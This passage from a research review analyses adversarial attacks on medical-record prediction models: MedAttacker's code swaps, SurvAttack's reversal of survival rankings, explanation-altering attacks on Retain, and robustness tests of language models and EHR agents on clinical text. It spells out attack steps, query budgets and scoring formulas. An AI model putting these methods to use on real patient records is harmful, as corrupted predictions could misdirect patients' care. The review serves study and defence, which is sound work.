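The head score can give equally important visits different scores, a weakness that carries over from text. Suppose a toy model applies the logistic function to a sum that starts at 0, and each of a patient's three visits adds 1.0. Removing any one visit lowers the probability by the same amount, from 0.953 to 0.881. But the visits' head scores are 0.231, 0.150 and 0.072, because the logistic function flattens as the sum grows. MedAttacker would at first have a 51% chance of choosing the first visit and a 16% chance of choosing the last.

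MedAttacker learns only where to make changes and finds the best substitute by testing the candidates, whereas the policy of Zang and colleagues also learns which substitutes to use. MedAttacker also appears to measure the effect of each swap against the record as altered so far, so a useless swap would not be rewarded for the effect of an earlier one.

The formulas in Ye and colleagues' paper use the model's risk score instead of the probability of the true class. Taken literally, they pick the substitute that raises the risk score most. This is right when the model correctly expects a patient to stay healthy, but it strengthens the prediction the attack is trying to flip when the model correctly expects a patient to become ill. In the paper's worked example, the risk score of a patient of the second kind falls, so the program presumably reverses the sign.

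### Data, models and limits

The experiments used three collections of insurance claims from a health information technology company. Each model predicted whether a patient would develop a particular disease.

| | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,320 | 11,240 | 9,540 |
| Patients with the disease | 3,080 | 2,810 | 2,385 |
| Test set | 1,848 | 1,686 | 1,431 |
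| Different codes | 8,692 | 8,802 | 7,813 |
| Average visits per patient | 38.7 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| Average codes per visit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ye and colleagues attacked three neural networks, Retain, SAnD and HiTANet. Retain is a recurrent network with attention, and SAnD is a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT. HiTANet (Luo, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the timing of visits. Its Transformer weights each visit, and a second attention step weights the different points in time. All four of HiTANet's developers also worked on MedAttacker.

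Every attack could change at most five codes and reach at most 20 visits per patient. The preprint explains that 20 visits is about half the length of an average record.

### Results against the text attacks

The competing attacks were DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, a version of PWWS that ranks codes by saliency alone, and the policy of Zang and colleagues, here called RL-Attack. A random attack served as a baseline. The figures below are percentage success rates from the published version.

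| Victim model | Random | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS, saliency only | PWWS | RL-Attack | MedAttacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, HiTANet | 1.62 | 11.69 | 12.50 | 14.99 | 19.97 | 18.78 | 23.05 |
| Heart failure, Retain | 0.97 | 6.44 | 6.11 | 6.98 | 8.77 | 7.90 | 8.98 |
| Heart failure, SAnD | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.81 | 1.35 | 3.46 |
| Heart failure, average | 0.99 | 6.11 | 6.42 | 8.19 | 10.52 | 9.34 | 11.83 |
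| Kidney disease, HiTANet | 1.25 | 10.79 | 14.71 | 15.66 | 19.69 | 17.85 | 21.89 |
| Kidney disease, Retain | 0.59 | 8.19 | 5.69 | 5.81 | 9.13 | 7.83 | 8.84 |
| Kidney disease, SAnD | 1.90 | 6.17 | 5.46 | 13.58 | 14.18 | 8.42 | 12.93 |
| Kidney disease, average | 1.25 | 8.38 | 8.62 | 11.68 | 14.33 | 11.37 | 14.55 |
| Dementia, HiTANet | 1.68 | 8.18 | 10.27 | 19.36 | 25.09 | 19.01 | 26.83 |
| Dementia, Retain | 1.26 | 7.62 | 6.08 | 11.60 | 14.26 | 11.18 | 14.68 |
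| Dementia, SAnD | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 4.61 | 5.38 | 2.10 | 4.40 |
| Dementia, average | 1.21 | 5.40 | 5.80 | 11.86 | 14.91 | 10.76 | 15.30 |

MedAttacker has the highest average on all three diseases and leads in six of the nine individual tests. PWWS leads in the other three.

Most of the margins are small. On heart failure records, MedAttacker flipped 166 of Retain's predictions and PWWS flipped 162, a difference of four patients out of 1,848. On kidney disease, the two averages differ by 0.22 percentage points. Ye and colleagues give one figure per test and don't report how much it would vary between runs. Some variation is likely, because the draws and the choice of candidate substitutes are both random.

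MedAttacker's lead also depends on one victim model, HiTANet. Across the three diseases, MedAttacker flipped 1,179 of HiTANet's predictions and PWWS flipped 1,060. On Retain and SAnD together, PWWS was slightly ahead, with 888 flips to MedAttacker's 870. The preprint attributes the advantage on HiTANet to MedAttacker's two-stage selection, which it says helps find the visits that matter most to a model that uses time. That is plausible, but HiTANet was the only one of the three models chosen for its use of time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using time from the effects of HiTANet's other features.

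These success rates are shares of the whole test set. Converting them to shares of correct predictions would require each model's original accuracy, which Ye and colleagues don't report.

MedAttacker also doesn't separate false alarms from missed illnesses, which have very different consequences for a patient. Sun and colleagues had found one kind of error harder to cause than the other. A quarter of the patients in each collection had the disease. If the dementia test set has the same mix, about 358 of its patients had dementia, so the 384 HiTANet predictions that MedAttacker flipped must include some for patients without it.

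Even the best rate is far below the 100% that Wang and colleagues reached in 2020 by changing a single code. Their search could add or delete any code, while MedAttacker could only swap a code for another in its category. The models and data also differ, but the limit on substitutes probably explains much of the gap. TextFooler's success rate also fell when Morris and colleagues tightened its limits.

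### What the comparison tests

The names DeepWordBug and TextBugger are slightly misleading here, because these baselines did not use misspellings. According to the preprint, all the score-based baselines chose substitutes as PWWS does, by testing candidates and keeping the most damaging one, so they differed only in how they chose which codes to change. The low success rates of DeepWordBug and TextBugger here are weak evidence about the original attacks, which get much of their strength from turning words into unknown tokens.

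Because the substitutes are held constant, the results can be used to compare the ranking rules. Ye and colleagues don't specify which of DeepWordBug's four scores they used. Replace-1 would have made the attack almost identical to the saliency-only version of PWWS, but the two have quite different results, such as 5.46% and 13.58% against SAnD on kidney disease. They probably used one of the scores based on the start or end of the sequence. If so, ranking codes that way worked less well than ranking them by removal.

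TextBugger did worse than random changes against SAnD on heart failure and dementia. This may be because its sentence filter would discard any visit that, taken alone, doesn't get the same label as the whole record. The filter could remove much of a patient's record if the risk becomes clear only from several visits together. For example, a single visit for high blood pressure might not lead a model to predict heart failure.

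### Which parts of MedAttacker matter

The preprint tests three weakened versions of MedAttacker on heart failure records against HiTANet.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 23.05% |
| Equal starting probabilities | 22.19% |
| No separate choice of visit | 20.83% |
| Substitutes drawn from a learned policy | 18.02% |

Testing the substitutes contributed most, about 93 of the 426 successful attacks. Starting from the contribution and saliency scores added about 16. These scores, inherited from DeepWordBug and removal scoring, therefore made little difference to the final result, although Ye and colleagues present them as how MedAttacker accounts for the order of visits.

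The figure in the last row is also slightly below RL-Attack's 18.78% on the same records. That version of MedAttacker still had the two-stage choice and the informed starting probabilities, so neither seems to have helped when the attack chose substitutes at random.

None of the three versions switches off the learning. An attacker who kept drawing from the starting probabilities without updating them might do nearly as well by making many attempts. These tests also cover only the combination of disease and model where MedAttacker had its largest lead over PWWS.

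Allowing the attack to make 15 changes instead of five raised its success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at five changes but letting it reach 40 visits instead of 20 raised the rate to 31.33%. Doubling the number of visits therefore helped at least as much as tripling the number of changes.

### How many queries it needs

Ye and colleagues report no query counts, but their settings allow an estimate. Twenty visits with 4.24 codes each contain about 85 codes. MedAttacker needs about 20 queries for the visit contributions, including one for the full record. It needs one more for an empty record, if the service accepts one, and 85 for the saliency scores. Each swap takes up to ten queries, so one attempt with five changes takes up to 50. The total through the first attempt is up to about 156 queries.

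If the first attempt on a record fails, the attack can take many more queries. The papers mention a setting of 500 without defining it. It is probably the number of attempts, in which case a failed attack could take about 25,000 queries. At one second per query, as with the commercial sentiment service that Zang and colleagues attacked, attacking one patient's record would take about seven hours. Storing earlier outputs would reduce the number of queries, since the attack will often repeat the same first swap.

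The baselines need far fewer queries. PWWS would take up to 941 on the same record: one for the original, 85 for saliency, 850 for the substitutes and five for the changes. The saliency-only version might need only about 136 if it tested substitutes just for the codes it reached. MedAttacker may therefore have had over 25 times as many queries as PWWS on difficult records, which makes its narrow lead less impressive.

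A greedy search that retested every code and substitute after each change would have been a stronger baseline. This kind of search did better than PWWS on short film reviews, and it would take just over 4,000 queries to make five changes.

### Comparison with a white-box attack

Ye and colleagues also compared MedAttacker with LAVA, An and colleagues' white-box attack, using Retain as the victim model. PWWS's results on Retain provide context for the comparison.

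| Attack on Retain | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA (white-box) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
| MedAttacker | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| PWWS | 8.77% | 9.13% | 14.26% |

LAVA did best on the first two diseases, as expected given its access to gradients. MedAttacker did best on dementia, where PWWS also beat LAVA by nearly as much. The preprint suggests that a smaller dataset may have left Retain poorly trained and its gradients inaccurate. However, the dementia dataset is only 15% smaller than the kidney disease dataset, on which LAVA came first.

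Another possible reason is that LAVA aims to make few, inconspicuous changes rather than to flip as many predictions as possible. A white-box attacker can also send ordinary queries, so the extra access can't make it weaker. MedAttacker's result on dementia therefore reflects a limitation of LAVA's search. Ye and colleagues also don't specify whether LAVA had to choose its substitutes from the same categories.

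### A patient whose risk fell from 0.70 to 0.33

The published paper illustrates the attack with a patient whose record has 23 codes over six visits. HiTANet correctly predicted heart failure, with a score of 0.70. MedAttacker changed three codes, which lowered the score to 0.33 and flipped the prediction.

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
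| 5 | 724.2, lumbago | 723.8, other syndromes affecting the neck |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis |

Ye and colleagues argue that the altered record keeps a similar meaning because each replacement comes from the same category as the original. They point to the change from lumbago to what they call cervical syndrome, both in a category they name "Spondylosis".

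Lumbago is pain in the lower back. The coding reference *2008 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 723.8* defines the replacement as "Other syndromes affecting cervical region", which means the neck. A doctor would examine and treat the two conditions differently, so the swap does not preserve the clinical meaning.

The shared category comes from a separate system, the Clinical Classifications Software. The ICD's own structure is finer, and Find-A-Code's *ICD-9-CM (ICD-9, ICD9, ICD9CM) Diagnosis Codes* lists neck conditions under 723 and lumbago under 724. The National Library of Medicine describes the software as a tool for analysing the costs, use and outcomes of care, with 285 diagnosis categories. The heart failure collection has 8,692 different codes, or about 30 per category if they cover all 285. Such broad groups help to compare what hospitals spend on back problems, but they are not lists of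 synonyms. MedAttacker also draws its ten candidates from a category at random, so it doesn't favour the closest ones.

The change to the alcohol code is arguably worse. It replaces current abuse with dependence in remission. Visits 3 and 4 still contain the code for alcohol abuse, so the altered record shows a patient in remission and then abusing alcohol at the next two visits. A relapse could explain this, but a careful reader might well question it. The lung codes are closer in meaning, although the new one omits the airway obstruction.

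A swap can change the meaning of a code without justifying a different prediction. Moving a pain from the back to the neck gives a doctor little reason to revise a patient's risk of heart failure, so a model that reacts strongly to this swap has a weakness. Replacing current alcohol abuse with remission, however, might reasonably lower the estimated risk. Ye and colleagues report only the combined effect of the three changes, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from each. They say that the altered record still looks reasonable to humans, but they did not ask doctors to judge this record or any other.

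### Advice on defence

The preprint's analysis ends with two suggestions for defenders that are not in the published version. One is to restrict who can see medical records, since five changes within 20 visits lowered a model's accuracy by up to 26.83 percentage points. The higher success rate with 40 visits gives some support to this suggestion. But doctors, billing staff and others with the clearest motives for altering codes need to see the records to do their jobs.

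The other suggestion is to build risk models from Transformers. MedAttacker succeeded less than 5% of the time against SAnD on heart failure and dementia, compared with 8.98% and 14.68% against Retain. Ye and colleagues think a Transformer is more robust because it processes all visits in parallel, whereas errors can accumulate in a recurrent network as it moves from one visit to the next.

Their own results contradict this advice. On kidney disease, MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD in 12.93% of cases and against Retain in only 8.84%. PWWS also succeeded more often against SAnD (14.18%) than against Retain (9.13%). HiTANet, which also contains a Transformer, as Luo and colleagues explain, was the easiest model to fool on all three diseases. Even SAnD's low rates on the other two diseases are hard to interpret without the models' original accuracy, because a model that confidently predicted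 good health for nearly every patient would also be difficult to flip but of little use to a hospital.

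## 2022 to 2026: Survival models, explanations and clinical text

Some hospital models, called survival models, predict how long a patient has until an illness begins, so that doctors can treat the most urgent cases first. *SurvAttack* presents the first black-box attack that tries to change a patient's priority under such a model. It can remove, add and replace medical codes, whereas MedAttacker, by Ye and colleagues, could only replace them.

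The attack's developers used records of 77,809 patients from a university medical center. The models predicted the time until acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and the attacker could see only that predicted time. The average patient had about 66 diagnosis and drug codes. About 84% of patients had no kidney injury before their records ended. Statisticians call these patients censored, because nobody knows how long they stayed well afterwards. They call the others observed.

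### The concordance index

Researchers often judge a survival model by its concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it puts in the right order. Ties count as half. Take three invented patients:

| Patient | What happened | Predicted time before the attack | Predicted time after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kidney injury after 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| B | Kidney injury after 3 years | 5 years | 5 years |
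| C | No injury, records end after 2 years | 4 years | 4 years |

A and B are comparable, and so are A and C, because C was still well when A fell ill. B and C are not comparable, because C may have fallen ill before or after B. Before the attack, the model orders both comparable pairs correctly, so the index is 1, even though its predicted times for A and B are too long. Raising A's prediction to 4.5 years would reverse only the pair with C and lower the index to 0.5. Raising it to 6 years would reverse both pairs and lower the index to 0.

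Random guessing gives an index of about 0.5. An index near 0 means the model ranks almost every pair backwards, so reversing the list would give an excellent ranking. An attacker can produce such a result reliably only if they know the correct order.

### Removing, adding and replacing codes

To change the predicted time for one patient, SurvAttack runs as follows:

1. Remove each code in turn and query the model. The change in the predicted time is ΔF.
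2. List each code's siblings, the other codes under the same parent in the ICD or, for drugs, in a classification called ATC. Keep a sibling only if its probability of appearing alongside the original code is above 0.75.
3. Add each remaining sibling that the record lacks, and measure ΔF again.
4. Score every removal and addition, using the similarity SI between the altered record and the original:

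   h = ΔF × e^(λ × SI)

5. Make the changes in order of score, starting with the highest to lengthen the predicted time or the lowest to shorten it. Keep a change only if it moves the prediction the right way. Before removing a code, check whether replacing it with a sibling would work better.
6. Stop when the prediction reaches its target. If an addition or replacement takes the similarity below 0.90, undo it and stop there, even if other changes remain untried.

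A neural network turns each record into a vector, and SI is the cosine between the two vectors. A larger λ gives similarity more weight. Suppose one change lengthens the predicted time by 0.5 years with a similarity of 0.90, and another lengthens it by 0.4 years with a similarity of 0.99. With λ = 1, their scores are 1.23 and 1.08, so the first change ranks higher. With λ = 5, their scores are 45.0 and 56.5, so the second ranks higher.

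The co-occurrence filter is stricter than MedAttacker's broad categories. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are siblings in the ICD, but they almost never appear in the same record, so the filter rejects that pair. It also rejects swapping a closed hip fracture for an open one. The filter is a sensible check on added codes but is less suitable for replacements, because two codes that often appear together may describe separate problems in the same patient.

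The filter also lets through some major changes. SurvAttack added a heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4% of attacks. The paper cites research linking heart attacks to a 2.6-fold higher risk of acute kidney injury, so a good model should change its prediction when a heart attack appears in the record.

In one case, SurvAttack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes, adding five, replacing four and removing two. The predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, while the similarity was still 0.96, well above the limit. A similarity score that stays this high after so many edits is weak evidence that a doctor would notice nothing, and the paper reports no check by doctors.

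### Reversing a whole ranking

To disrupt the ranking of a group, the attack first shortens the predicted times of all censored patients. It then takes the observed patients one at a time, moving the first one's prediction above those of all censored patients and each later one's just above the previous one's. This reverses the order only if the attack begins with the patient who stayed well longest. The paper describes the opposite order, which would sort the patients correctly, so the program presumably differs from the description.

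The developers attacked four models using data from 3,549 patients, 565 of whom had an observed event. They also adapted TextBugger and PWWS to medical records. The table gives the concordance index before and after each attack.

| Victim model and patients | No attack | Adapted TextBugger | Adapted PWWS | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC, all patients | 0.711 | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv, all patients | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
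| N-MTLR, all patients | 0.624 | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.060 |
| DeepHit, all patients | 0.653 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| CoxCC, observed only | 0.549 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv, observed only | 0.550 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.413 |
| N-MTLR, observed only | 0.517 | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.393 |
| DeepHit, observed only | 0.559 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.481 |

The paper concludes that SurvAttack beats the other attacks on all four models, but adapted TextBugger did more damage to N-MTLR, and adapted PWWS did more damage to DeepHit when all the patients were observed.

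The paper labels TextBugger's 0.011 as a result for observed patients only, but its column labels for N-MTLR and DeepHit appear to be in the wrong order. Three of the paper's four test cases use the same patients and differ only in whom the attack targets, so they should have the same index before any attack, but under the printed labels they don't. The text also gives N-MTLR's overall fall as 56.47 points, which matches the column labelled "observed". The table above corrects the order.

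The results for observed patients fall much less, by 8 to 14 points, so most of the drop in the other four rows comes from pairing observed patients with censored ones. The attack makes patients who will soon have a kidney injury look safer than patients who stayed well for longer.

To do this, the attacker must know which patients will have an injury and in what order. The paper suggests that this knowledge could come from medical judgment or an earlier, accurate analysis. In the experiments, it came from the patients' actual outcomes, which nobody knows when a model makes a real prediction. An attacker who relied on a doctor's estimates would make some changes in the wrong direction.

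Moving a single patient up the queue is more realistic, because the attacker only has to shorten that patient's predicted time and doesn't need to know anyone's true outcome. They would still need many records to calculate which codes occur together and to train the similarity network. The paper dismisses transfer attacks as unrealistic partly because they need training data, but its own attack has a similar requirement.

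### Changing the reasons for a prediction

Retain, one of the models that MedAttacker targeted, also shows doctors how much each entry in a record contributed to the prediction. In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, Razmi, Lou and colleagues altered these explanations without changing the prediction. A doctor who trusted an altered explanation might look for the cause of a patient's risk in the wrong place.

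This is a white-box attack on measurements rather than codes. The model predicted death from the same MIMIC-III measurements that Sun and colleagues had prepared for their attack. For an original record X, the attack looks for an altered record X′ that minimizes:

α‖Φ(X′) − ω‖ + γ‖X′ − X‖₁ + β × max(Z_other(X′) − Z_original(X′), 0)

Φ(X′) is the table of contributions for the altered record, and ω is the explanation the attacker wants, such as one taken from another patient. The second term keeps the changes small. The third penalizes the attack if the model's output for the other class exceeds its output for the original class. Whenever the prediction flips, the attack halves α and doubles β until the original prediction returns.

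The altered explanations moved towards the target, especially when the attack could make larger changes. RADAR, a detector built for medical records, detected every ordinary adversarial example against Retain but far fewer of the examples from this attack. A version of the attack that also kept the model confident in its original prediction was generally harder to detect.

Some change in the explanation is unavoidable, because Retain calculates each entry's contribution by multiplying its weight by its value. If a laboratory result with a weight of 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.3 even if all the weights stay the same. The explanation then correctly describes how the model used a false record, so checking the record would be a better defence than changing how the model explains its predictions.

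Razmi and colleagues propose a defence that tries to repair the record with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The auto-encoder is trained on unaltered records and tends to smooth out large, isolated changes. The doctor then sees the explanation for the reconstructed record. In a test on 100 patients, this restored the original explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of a record. The attack was designed without regard to the auto-encoder, so a white-box attacker who knew about it might do better.

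### Searched changes and ordinary noise in clinical text

No black-box attack on sequences of medical codes appears to have followed SurvAttack in 2025 or 2026. Many researchers in those years instead tested language models on clinical text. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes a model's vulnerability to adversarial changes from its natural robustness, which is its stability when harmless details of the input vary.

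A noise test applies changes chosen in advance instead of searching for the most damaging one, so it measures how a model handles typical variation but gives little information about the worst case. Papers often use the same terms for both methods. In *CLINIC*, a benchmark of medical questions in 15 languages, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) use the term "adversarial" for five preset kinds of noise, including misspelled medical terms and confusing abbreviations. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports an "attack success rate" of 25.4% for replacing concepts throughout the text of biomedical papers. Neither paper's results can be compared with the success rate of a search such as TextFooler.

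The survey *SoK* (2024) describes an attack that used inconspicuous typos to mislead software that assigns ICD codes to doctors' notes. Clinical notes contain many abbreviations and accidental typos, which could make deliberate typos harder to spot.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) limits its attacks to medically plausible values. It caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for patients under 60, 150 for those aged 60 to 79 and 160 for older patients. Many real patients have higher readings, so these limits also exclude some plausible records.

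*AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested an extreme case in which the attacker knew the correct diagnosis and inserted a contradictory one into the text accompanying images of skin lesions. The accuracy of three leading models fell from about 60% to nearly zero. The study describes this result as an upper bound, not an estimate of how often such attacks would happen.

### Reworded cases

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer when a medical question is reworded but keeps its meaning. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword each of 200 multiple-choice questions in ten set ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

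Similarity scores are a poor check on such changes, since "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as nearly the same. The researchers therefore used three models that predict whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if at least two predicted that each version followed from the other. After review by language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained. This is a much stricter check on meaning than most synonym attacks use.

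The 16 models tested, all open and with at most 8 billion parameters, changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewordings. On 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. In one question set, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on only 7% of the rewordings, but this affected 20% of the questions. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable.

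The higher figures are closer to what an attacker could achieve, but they also include questions that a rewording helped the model answer. A search through thousands of rewordings would probably affect more questions than these ten fixed types did. Compressing the models to save memory also caused part of the instability. At full precision, the share of affected questions for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20% to 12%.

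### Edited radiology reports

An adversarial example should leave the correct answer unchanged, but some clinical tests change it on purpose. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of radiology reports by replacing terms, such as "mild" with "severe". They asked six language models to summarize the edited reports for patients. A good summary should reflect the new wording, so a model that ignored the edit would fail this test but pass an ordinary robustness test.

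The researchers replaced up to 16 terms in each of 300 reports. GPT-5-mini, the most faithful model overall, fully reflected the edits in about 39% of its summaries and partly reflected them in another 43%. It missed 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of changes to how certain a finding was, but only 8.1% of changes to the disease itself. A patient could therefore read the right diagnosis with the wrong location or degree of certainty.

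Between 28% and 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries also contained statements with no basis in the report, compared with 35% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a sample of 100 such statements from GPT-5-mini, 45 were unsupported recommendations for follow-up. These rates apply only to edited reports, so they don't show how many of the statements the edits caused. GPT-5 did the grading and agreed with two radiologists only moderately often, about as often as they agreed with each other.

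### Questions that the records can't answer

Language models can also work as agents that search a hospital database. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 1,008 pairs of questions about patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same source as MIMIC-III. Each pair has a "clean" question that the records can answer and a "noise" question that they can't. The researchers changed one condition in the question and left the database unchanged, so the test measures how agents handle unsupported questions rather than corrupted records.

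In one question, an agent had to find the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0. It reported a dose given at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. The agent should have given no answer and shown why the records didn't support one.

| Model | Clean questions | Noise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
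| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% |

All seven are older than the leading models of late 2026. Declining to answer a noise question counted as a failure unless the agent had found valid evidence for declining, so the fall in the average doesn't mean that agents gave false answers to 62% of these questions. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of them, but had found valid evidence for this in only about a third of those cases.

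The small model Qwen3-14B improved after training on similar tasks, first with successful examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noise questions. Simply instructing models to check the evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on noise questions by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.5.

### Codes with the wrong date

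Ordinary errors in medical codes can do as much damage as some attacks. *EHR2Trace* (2026) examined diagnoses whose dates in a dataset were earlier than when they became available to doctors. A model trained on such data can use information from a patient's future.

In tests on 131,007 patients in MIMIC-IV, a model trained on backdated diagnoses had an AUC of 0.965 when the test diagnoses were also backdated, but only 0.642 when it was given just the diagnoses available at the time. A model trained and tested on correctly dated diagnoses had an AUC of 0.829, so the backdated training data made the model look better in testing but perform worse under realistic conditions.
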